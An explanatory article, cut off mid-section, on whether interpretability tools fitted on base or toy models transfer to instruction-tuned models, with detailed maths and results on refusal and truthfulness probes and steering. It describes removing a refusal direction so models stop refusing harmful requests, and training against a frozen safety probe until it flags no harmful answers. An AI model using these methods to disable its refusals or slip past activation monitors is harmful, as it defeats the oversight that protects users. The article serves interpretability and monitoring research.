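# Do Interpretability Tools Built on Base or Toy Models Work on Instruction-Tuned Models?

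## What the tools do, and what instruction tuning changes

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its output from its input. For large language models, it has produced classifiers that detect a concept in the model's internal numbers, vectors that steer the model's behaviour, and methods for tracing an answer back to the parts of the model that caused it. Researchers developed many of these tools on base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, or on toy models, which are small networks with an artificial task and a mechanism that a person can find or has built in. The systems that people talk to are instruction-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions and converse. Some tools work nearly as well after this further training and others stop working, and studies often use the word "transfer" for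 quite different tests.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token can include information from the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token from that activation.

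A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the step as

x_next = x + Attn(x) + FFN(x + Attn(x))

where Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and FFN is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Because everything in it arrives by addition, it is reasonable to ask whether a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and what happens if someone adds the direction from outside.

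The task of telling harmful requests from harmless ones can illustrate all the tools. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave base and instruction-tuned models 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests from two public prompt collections and recorded the models' activations.

### Four kinds of tool

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest version subtracts the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The result is a direction, r, and the probe scores a new request by how far its activation lies along r. The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A high AUC means that the information is present at that layer and token, but the model may not use it.

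Steering uses a direction such as r to change the model's computation. Du and colleagues add r to the activations at one layer to make a model refuse harmless requests. To stop it refusing harmful ones, they remove r at all layers, replacing each activation h with h − (h·u)u, where u is r scaled to length 1. They then count the answers that open with a phrase such as "I can't". Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing capability, but steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect on behaviour.

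Researchers use attribution methods to find the place in a model that is responsible for an output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a harmful request and stores its activations, then runs it on a harmless one and swaps in a single stored activation at one layer and one token. If the model now refuses, the activation at that location matters for refusal. Each location requires a separate run of the model. Gradients give an estimate with less computation. A small change d in an activation changes the output by roughly the gradient multiplied by d, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every location. Zhang and colleagues recommend using this approximation for screening, before the slower interventions.

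Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled requests to begin with. Models appear to pack more concepts into an activation than it has numbers, so that a single number may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE tries to unpack this. It is a small network that turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, a, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises

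‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the first term punishes bad reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, punishes using many features at once. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, by Zhang and colleagues' account. Only afterwards does someone go through the features and look for one that is active on harmful requests and quiet on harmless ones.

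### What post-training does to a model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example conversations. Preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), pushes it towards the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then rewards it for correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics or code. Some recent recipes also merge several specialised models into one.

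Developers combine these stages in different ways, so "instruction-tuned" covers a range of treatments. The Olmo 3 models, whose training record is public, include a reasoning version and a conversational one, which the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes in separate chapters. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the conversational 7B model starts its SFT from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. It trains on about 2.2 million further examples, then on about 260,000 preference pairs, and then goes through a round of reinforcement learning. Another branch applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A tool could easily work on a model trained by one of these routes and fail on a model trained by the other.

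Instruction tuning most obviously changes the weights of the base model the tool was fitted on, and it does so in small steps. Lambert gives the peak learning rate of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, as 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower. Small steps can still rotate a concept's direction or move the model's activations into regions that the tool's fitting data never covered. Most of the change seems to happen early. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, followed two model families checkpoint by checkpoint as they judged whether a human or an AI had written a textbook summary, and found that the change in their answers was essentially complete after SFT.

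The input also changes. A base model continues plain text, while an instruction-tuned model receives text inside a chat template, whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. The last of these tokens open the assistant's turn, just before the answer begins. A tool fitted on plain text was fitted without the template tokens, which can considerably affect the model's behavior. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the template tokens that follow the user's request, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B.

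They also found that the running example combines two concepts, harmfulness and refusal. At the request's last token, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the template's last token they cluster by whether the model will refuse. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the direction from the request's last token tended to change the answer to yes. Steering along the direction from the template's last token still produced "No", which here is both a refusal and a judgment that the request is harmless. So moving a harmfulness probe a few tokens later may turn it into a refusal probe without anyone noticing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different method in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts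 in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained one SAE-like dictionary jointly on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the features specific to the chat model were tied to template tokens, and several responded to different triggers for refusal.

Instruction tuning also changes the output. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy, while the tuned model answers that it is Paris. This complicates any test that scores outputs, because a base model that follows a dangerous request with a second one has not refused, but has not exactly complied either.

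Finally, some behaviours are uncommon before post-training. In Du and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests as a base model, 99% after SFT, and 98% in its final instruct version. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in all three cases. But the base model did not refuse most of the harmful requests used to compute its direction, so that direction may reflect the topic of the requests more than refusal.

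### Three claims under one name

If someone fits a refusal direction on a base model and reports that it works on chat models, they could mean one of three things. The same vector may steer the chat model without refitting (unchanged reuse). The method may work when someone runs it again on the chat model's own activations (refitting). Or a fact learned about the base model, such as that a single direction controls refusal, may also be true of the chat model (a shared finding).

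Refitting a direction on the instruction-tuned model can work even when reusing the base model's direction fails. With no direction added, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses none of the harmless test requests. Adding its own refusal direction makes it refuse all of them, while adding the base model's direction makes it refuse 8%. Good results from a refitted direction therefore do not show whether the base model's direction still works.

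A base model and its tuned version can store facts in similar places even if activations copied from one don't always work in the other. Du and colleagues mapped where each model keeps a fact by patching activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence about Seattle. Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher. But activations copied from a tuned model into its base model often failed to restore the right answer, while copying from base to tuned nearly always worked.

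The reverse also happens: a tool carries over and the finding does not. Laubrock tested six model families on negated statements ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"). Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not follow what the probes could read. Post-training repaired those answers. In one of the repaired models, OLMo 2, probes swapped between the base and the final version lost nothing in the upper layers. Someone who had reused the base probe would have been right to trust it, and wrong to go on believing that the model's answers ignore the truth of such statements. (With probes this close to perfect, a small loss from the swap would not have shown.)

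### Measuring the gap

Unchanged reuse has a natural reference, the native tool, which is what the same method yields when someone refits it on the target model. The gap is the native tool's result minus the reused tool's result on the same test. A gap of ten points is minor if the native tool achieves a hundred and serious if it achieves twelve, so it helps to put the two on a common scale. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, do this with a ratio they call recovery:

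R = (E_reused − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E is the measured effect and E_0 is the result with no tool. For a probe scored by AUC, E_0 would be 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues transfer their tools between models through a fitted linear map, but the ratio also applies to a tool copied without changes.

In an invented example, a chat model refuses 4 of 100 harmless requests without intervention. Its own refusal direction raises that to 84, and the base model's direction raises it to 24. The gap between the two directions is 60 points, and R = (24 − 4) / (84 − 4) = 0.25, so the reused direction recovers a quarter of the native effect. An R of 1 means the reused tool works as well as the native one. R is negative if the reused tool does worse than no tool, and it exceeds 1 if the reused tool does better than the native one.

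The ratio R is unreliable when the native tool is weak. If the chat model's own direction had raised refusals only from 4 to 6, and the carried one had raised them to 8, R would be 2 because of a difference of only a few prompts. Armstrong and colleagues report plain accuracy for their sentiment probe because the native probe is near chance in some models. They also run random directions of the same size through every test, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb a model's answers. These random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal that the native direction induced, so it is hard to attribute the carried tools' results to general disturbance.

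A refitted tool is already the native tool, so it has to be compared with a simple method that ignores the model's internals. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. On short German chat messages, Laubrock's probes distinguished human from AI authorship with a median AUC of about 0.83 (converted from the paper's own scale), while a classifier using word frequencies reached about 0.89. The probes found real information, but getting it didn't require a language model's activations.

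### Why the work began on simpler models

Much of the reason is the compute these tools require. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the compute needed grows with the number of layers and the length of the activations. Patching every position of a 50-token prompt at every layer of a 32-layer model takes 1,600 runs for one pair of prompts. Access is also a constraint, because all of these tools require a model's internals, and comparing a model before and after tuning requires both versions. Checkpoints from the stages in between are rarer still, and were available for three of the six base models that Laubrock studied.

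Toy models are also useful for testing tools, because when researchers have built a mechanism or worked it out completely, they can tell whether a tool points to the wrong component. Researchers don't have this knowledge of an ordinary chat model, but they can run a partial version of the test by training a model to have a known odd behaviour (a "model organism") and checking whether a tool finds it. Minder and colleagues note that much earlier work on how fine-tuning changes a model used toy models or followed one narrow circuit, and that it is unclear whether those approaches would scale to the fine-tuning that large models undergo.

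## Why a tool built on one model may fail on another

A probe or a steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of an activation. It works on a second model only if those coordinates carry roughly the same information there, and similar behaviour does not guarantee that. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give every possible output the same score on every input. Each model computes those scores by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix. If both matrices have full rank, an invertible linear map (with a constant shift if the scores include one) converts one model's activations into the other's. Every linear probe on the first model therefore has an equally good counterpart on the second, but the counterpart's numbers may be quite different because the map can rotate and stretch the space.

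Instruction tuning poses less of a problem in one respect, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights and therefore the same coordinates. The size of the problem depends on how far training shifts those coordinates. We can't determine this from the theorem, which covers only the last layer and models with identical outputs.

### How much a rotation costs

Suppose a base model's activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round Gaussian clouds, each with spread σ in every direction. The best linear probe scores each prompt by its position along u, the unit vector that points from the centre of the safe cloud to the centre of the unsafe one. After tuning, the clouds are still round and their centres are a distance D apart, but the direction from the safe centre to the unsafe one has turned by an angle θ, from u to v.

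The native probe scores along v. Its two groups of scores have means D apart and spread σ, so their separation in units of the spread is d' = D/σ. The reused probe still scores along u, where the gap between the means is D(u·v) = D cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in all directions. Therefore

d'_reused / d'_native = (D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

A turn of 10° costs 1.5% of the separation, 30° costs 13%, and 60° costs half. At 90° the reused probe is guessing.

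To compare this with published results, one has to convert AUC into separation. The score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one is Gaussian with mean d'σ and spread √2σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for d' gives

d' = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied this to base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them by fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. In Qwen2.5-14B, distillation turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 31.2°, which predicts a share of cos 31.2° ≈ 0.86. The base model's probe had a mean AUC of 0.903 on the distilled model, and the native probe had 0.923. These convert to separations of 1.84 and 2.02, and their ratio is about 0.91.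 (The paper reports 92%, the average of the ratios from eight held-out groups of prompts.)

The predicted loss of separation would have been hard to notice from AUC alone, because AUC changes little near the top of its scale when separation falls. If the reused probe had kept only 0.86 of the separation, its AUC would have been about 0.889, or 0.034 below the native probe's.

One case cannot confirm or refute the cosine rule either. The interval around the 92% extends about 11 points in each direction, which includes the predicted value. The reused probe did better than predicted in all four distilled models that Tsatsos tested, but among the four instruction-tuned models it did better in some and worse in others. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, the direction had turned by only 17.4°, so the probe should have kept 95%, but it kept 88%.

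### Rotation that a probe does not register

A linear probe's score is w·x + b, where x is the activation, w the probe's weights and b a constant. Any change in x perpendicular to w doesn't affect the score. Lee and Kondor call the directions that a set of probes can't detect the probe-invisible subspace. For a single probe on Qwen2.5-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, this subspace has 5,119 dimensions. Training can change activations a great deal within it without changing the probe's score.

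An invented example shows how this affects the cosine rule. A probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and two classes have centres that differ by (2, 0), with spread 1 along both axes. Training changes the difference to (2, 1.2). The direction has turned by 31°, but the reused probe separates the classes exactly as well as before, because the first coordinate of the difference is still 2. It does worse only relative to the native probe, which can now also use the second coordinate and reaches a separation of √(4 + 1.44) = 2.33. The reused probe keeps 2/2.33 = 0.86 of the native probe's separation, which equals cos 31°, as the rule predicts.

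Now suppose the prompts within each class vary three times as much along the second axis. The extra noise means this axis adds little to the native probe's separation, which is √(4 + 1.44/9) = 2.04. The reused probe keeps 98% of that separation, even though the angle is still 31°. This could explain why the probes on the distilled models did better than their angles suggested. Tsatsos offers a similar explanation, but only as an exploratory one.

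The example also helps explain the result for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B. The base model's probe had an AUC of 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the instruction-tuned one, so tuning did not reduce its accuracy. It kept a smaller share of the native probe's performance because the native probe had improved more, to 0.951. When a reused tool recovers only part of the native effect, it is worth checking whether the tool got worse or the target got easier.

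But training does more than rotate activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed near chance. The information was still present, since a linear map with a constant shift, fitted without labels on activations of the same inputs, restored native performance in all nine cases. A map restricted to rotation undid only about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required stretching or skewing the space along a few dozen directions.

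Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found similar drift in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan froze linear probes fitted on these models, updated the models in twelve ways, and counted how often a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, caused such a drop in 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices caused such a drop in 43–54% of tests. Averaged over all updates, probes for personal information had large drops most often (57%) and probes for refusal least often (8%), even though some updates trained refusal directly. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the lost performance, and a realignment that needed no labels repaired all 111 stale probes in the repair test.

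These failure rates seem to conflict with Tsatsos's results, since distillation on 800,000 examples is much heavier training than Duan's fine-tuning. Layer choice may explain part of the gap. Tsatsos chose the layer where a direction worked best on the training prompts, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers and found the failures concentrated in particular combinations of probe and layer. Duan also started with instruction-tuned models, so the percentages describe later updates, not the step from base to chat.

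### Coverage: what a map between models can carry

Armstrong and colleagues worked out when a map like the ones behind these repairs can carry a tool from one model to another. They run a source model and a target model on the same unlabelled prompts and record one activation per prompt from each. With the source's activations as the rows of a matrix X and the target's as the rows of Y, both centred on their means, ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

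‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the target's activations. The second keeps W small where the data do little to determine it, and λ sets how strongly. W then maps a direction δ in the source model to δW in the target.

The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. Suppose the two models really do correspond linearly, so that Y = XA plus noise for some matrix A. The native tool is then δA on average, while the carried tool comes out as δSA, where

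S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Any difference between the two tools therefore comes from S. Along each principal axis of the data, S multiplies the tool by s/(s + λ), where s is the data's energy on that axis (the sum of the squared coordinates). The factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they do not vary at all. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the tool's length that remains:

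c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

Suppose two-dimensional data has energy 99 on the first axis and 0 on the second, with λ = 1. The two factors are 99/100 = 0.99 and 0/1 = 0. A tool δ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.594, 0), so c = 0.594. The tool loses its larger component even if the source and target are the same model, because the regression had no data to learn what the second axis corresponds to. The carried tool points 53° away from the original, and by the cosine rule a probe along it would keep 60% of the separation.

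A few suitable prompts can correct most of this error. If they add an energy of 1 on the second axis, the factor there rises from 0 to 1/2, the carried tool becomes (0.594, 0.4), and the error shrinks from 53° to 19°. With an energy of 99 on both axes, the carried tool points in the same direction as the original and is slightly shorter.

For two models that correspond linearly but are not identical, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the sine of the angle between the expected carried tool and the native one is at most κ√(1 − c²). The factor κ is at least 1 and is large when A shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the first version of the example, κ is 1 and the bound is 0.804, close to the true sine of 0.8. When κ is large, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

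### The test on 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues tried this on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. The refusal results cover 100 of these pairs, because Mistral-7B initially refused only 9% of harmful requests, too few for it to serve as a target. A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect of the target's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless unlabelled requests to the map's data raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%.

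The controls included plain random directions and a random direction from the source model that was passed through the general map and applied at the same strength. The mapped direction recovered essentially nothing, so the map does not turn arbitrary vectors into refusal directions.

The coverage score tracked these differences well. Refusal runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs with c below 0.8 recovered 4%. The general map's coverage score averaged 0.88. The data must cover the kind of activation that the tool reads, not just the same topic. The 5,400 questions included 600 from ARC, a set of science exam questions, but the general map recovered only 16% of the accuracy gained from a direction that picks out correct ARC answers. That direction reads the activation at the end of a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map's data contained only the questions.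 By the same reasoning, plain text may not cover the activations that a tool reads at the end of a chat template.

Coverage does not explain all of the variation. With the general map, average refusal recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma 2 2B, and the score did not predict which pairs would do well. A small sample can also give a poor result by chance. The weakest of the 500 runs with 32 added prompts recovered 44%.

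Carrying over the refusal direction, which recovers 102%, also saves less work than it seems to. A direction computed directly in the target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests recovers 97%, and it needs no other labels. The refusal result is therefore more interesting as evidence that these models represent refusal in corresponding ways than as a shortcut. Carrying does save labels for the other tools. The ARC direction, carried over using unlabelled answers to 200 questions, worked as well as one computed in the target from about 25 labelled questions.

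For the step from base to instruction-tuned models there is much less evidence. Armstrong and colleagues took four base models and carried tools from each into its own instruction-tuned version, with these average recoveries:

| Tool | General map | With unlabelled task prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, ARC | 44% | 80% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 85% | 99% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90% | 101% |

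TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each figure is an average over four pairs from a single run, and the prompts had the same plain format in both models. Armstrong and colleagues used all three tools to read information out of a model, not to steer it. They left out refusal because base models do not refuse reliably. The table therefore supports carrying a probe from a base model to its chat version through a fitted map, but even combined with the 102%, it doesn't show that a base model's refusal direction would carry over too.

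### Failures that the angle does not reveal

A tool can fail even when a feature's direction is unchanged and lies in a region the data cover well. For example, the feature may respond to different inputs after tuning. Suppose an SAE feature in a base model is active on any mention of explosives, but after tuning the same direction is active only when a user asks for help making them. The SAE would reconstruct the activations as well as before, but anyone relying on the feature's old description would misread it. In SAE work that Tsatsos summarises, Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift.

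Differences in input can also make a tool fail. The refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the chat template also appears in SAE features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that refusal features in two instruction-tuned models were active mainly on the closing template tokens, and that their activity dropped sharply when those tokens were missing. Refusals also fall when experiments delete these tokens, but the paper attributes much of that fall to the unfamiliar input, so fewer refusals need not mean that the refusal features are absent.

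A changed prompt can break a probe even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe trained on activations from the original prompt had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt. On versions of the prompt adapted by training, it scored between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding of the same length lowered the score by a similar amount, so at least part of the loss had little to do with the content that training gave the prompts. Tsatsos gave the instruction-tuned models raw text with no chat template, which isolates the effect of the new weights. But people use those models with the template, so the stable AUCs in Tsatsos's study may not hold in normal use.

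A third problem is that tuning can shift the scores while the cutoff stays fixed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor in use needs a cutoff above which it flags a request. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for unsafe prompts and −1 for safe ones. With a cutoff of 0, the probe catches 84% of the unsafe prompts and flags 16% of the safe ones. If tuning adds 0.5 to every score, the AUC is still 0.92, but the probe now flags 31% of the safe prompts. Tsatsos saw a similar effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default cutoff, the base probes flagged 29–42% of these requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, while AUC on the test set containing them changed by at most 0.042.

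The shift can also go the other way. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning against a frozen probe pushed the scores of harmful answers below its fixed cutoff until the probe flagged none of them, although the two classes remained separable. Recalibrating the cutoff on the tuned model fixes this kind of shift, but only if someone knows to check for it.

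### Directions that can be read but do not steer

Even an accurate probe may read a concept along a direction that has little influence on the model's answers. The earlier example with the noisy second axis shows how this can happen. The difference between the class means was (2, 1.2), and the spreads were 1 and 3. The best probe divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (2, 0.13), a direction 27° away from the mean difference. This direction makes a better probe because it gives the noisy axis less weight, but adding it to an activation moves the activation almost entirely along the first axis. If later layers rely on the second axis, the model's answers will change very little.

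Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a continuous range of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + tI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ describes the spread within the classes. With a small t, the direction corrects strongly for the spread. As t grows, it approaches the plain mean difference, the usual choice for steering. A harder push changes more of everything, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average shift in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

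Probing worked best when t was near the average variance within the classes, with an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with t between 10 and 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, steering with a direction near the best probe moved the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was.

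The angles between the probe-like directions and the mean difference explain most of the weak steering in two of the models. The cosines were only 0.25–0.46. The probe-like directions disturbed neutral text less, so Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, but this was not enough to compensate. If only the component along the mean difference mattered, steering truthfulness with the probe-like directions would have about a third of the effect of steering with the mean difference. The measured figures were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma, so this explanation fits Llama and Qwen fairly well and Gemma badly.

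How weak a probe is as a steering vector also depends on the concept and the texts. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The main experiment used somewhat different texts for the probe and the steering test. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the best steering directions still lay closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. But in Gemma, the probe-like direction for truthfulness had steered worse before and now steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference. The best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering throughout, but the disadvantage of steering with a probe varied.

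Steering vectors and probes need different maps when they are moved to another model. A steering vector is a displacement, so a map from model A to model B converts it for use in B. A probe scores A's activations, so using it in B requires the reverse map, from B's activations to A's. Transferred this way, probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's AUC above chance across twelve combinations of model pair and concept. Mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of the 12 combinations.

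That comparison somewhat favours the probes, because AUC is compressed near its maximum. When AUC is converted to separation, the carried probes kept 65–79%, still more than steering kept in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine of the twelve were inconclusive under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted the maps on neutral text. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on that kind of text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. According to Armstrong and colleagues' account, a map fitted on general text should lose part of a tool on texts like these, so some of the missing steering effect may come from the maps' poor coverage rather than from any difference in how the models use the concept.

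## Probes and directions taken from a base model and used unchanged

The simplest way to reuse a base model's probe or direction is to copy it unchanged, with no map to correct for rotation. Du and colleagues tried this for truthfulness and refusal and got nearly opposite results.

### Truthfulness carries over

For truthfulness, they used six sets of 164 to 1,496 short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The otter is a mammal". In each model, they recorded the activation h at the last token (at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B) and took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction t.

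The probe classifies a statement as true when h·t is positive. Du and colleagues always computed the direction t on five of the six sets and tested it on the sixth, so a direction that worked only for cities or only for animals would have failed.

They also steered with t, adding or subtracting it at layers 8 to 12 while the model judged a statement TRUE or FALSE. Let P be the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For a false statement, the steering effect is

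(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

which is the share of the possible movement towards TRUE that the steering achieved. If P goes from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9 = 0.89. A similar formula covers true statements pushed towards FALSE.

These are the results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test set | Probe accuracy, native | Probe accuracy, from base | Steering effect, native | Steering effect, from base |
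|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe did better than the native one on three sets and worse on the other three. Results in Mistral-7B were similar, with differences between −0.2 and +4.7 points. The base model's probe can do better because neither probe was fitted on the test set. Some of the gaps are also tiny. For example, the native probe classified only about four more of the 164 animal statements correctly.

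An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, so recovery is the ratio of the two effects. It lies between 96% and 106%. For example, when the input claims that Paris is in China, the Instruct model answers FALSE with near certainty, but with either direction added, it answers TRUE with probability 0.94.

Truthfulness was a favourable case for reusing a base model's probe. Every model received the same plain prompts, and nearly all could do the task before and after tuning. Du and colleagues dropped the SFT version of Mistral from the probe tests because it did no better than guessing. Tuning also seems to have made some true and false statements easier to tell apart. The base model's probe correctly classified 81% of the city statements in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model.

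### Refusal mostly does not

For refusal, Du and colleagues tried every layer and token position in each model and kept the direction that worked best in that model. They then added it while the model responded to 100 harmless requests and counted the refusals. The last column shows the recovery formula applied to their figures.

| Target model | No direction added | Its own direction | Base model's direction | Recovery |
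|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% | 37% |

In tests that instead removed a direction from the chat models, the base model's direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma but worked nearly as well as the chat model's own in Qwen.

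The SFT model in the second row comes from the Tülu 3 project, whose researchers fine-tuned the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their own data. It is a separate model, not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. This makes it more surprising that adding the SFT model's refusal direction to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of the harmless requests. The two models' refusal directions are nearly interchangeable, at least from the SFT model to the Instruct model. The base model's direction has very low cosine similarity with both of them.

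The SFT model's 85% refusal rate is hard to explain, because the base model's direction produces only 59% in the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse, and that preference training reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But the SFT and Instruct models also differ in their fine-tuning data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. The tendency also doesn't show up without steering, when both models refuse at most 1% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length to the SFT model would be a useful check. If that also caused many refusals, the 85% would be weak evidence of an effect specific to the base model's direction.

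### Why the refusal direction might fail

One candidate explanation is the base model's low refusal rate, which may leave its direction reflecting the topic of the requests more than refusal.

A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones along two perpendicular axes. The first is topic, with a difference of 1. The second is refusal, which contributes k, but only on requests that the model refuses. The base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and the Instruct model refuses 98% and 0%, so their directions are

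r_base = (1, 0.20k)
r_instruct = (1, 0.98k)

Adding the base model's direction therefore supplies only about a fifth as much of the refusal component, which could well be too little to make the Instruct model refuse.

It doesn't explain the low cosine similarity, though. The angle between these two directions is widest when k = 1/√(0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 2.26, and even then their cosine is 0.75, so something else must also differ for the cosine to be very low. Tuning may have moved the refusal axis, or the two directions may come from different places in the prompt.

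For Llama, Du and colleagues took the Instruct model's direction from the last token of the prompt and the base model's from the fourth token from the end. The base model's prompt ends with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon. If these are three tokens, as one would expect, the fourth from the end is the last token of the request. In chat models, Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at that position and refusal at the end of the template. Du and colleagues may therefore have compared a harmfulness direction from the base model with a refusal direction from the Instruct model.

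Token position can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma and Qwen, Du and colleagues took both directions from the last token at the same layer, yet recovery was still only 10% in Gemma and 37% in Qwen. Prompt format might still matter, since Qwen had the best recovery of the three chat models and its base model received essentially the chat model's template. But Qwen is also by far the smallest of the three, so its size could explain the better recovery.

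The length of the directions could also matter. Du and colleagues added each direction at its own length, and a base model that separates the two kinds of request less strongly gives a shorter vector, which has a weaker effect when added. Removing a direction doesn't depend on its length, so the removal results in Llama and Gemma suggest that the base model's direction points the wrong way there. In Qwen, where removal worked but addition mostly did not, the added vector may have been too short.

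### Base models that already refuse

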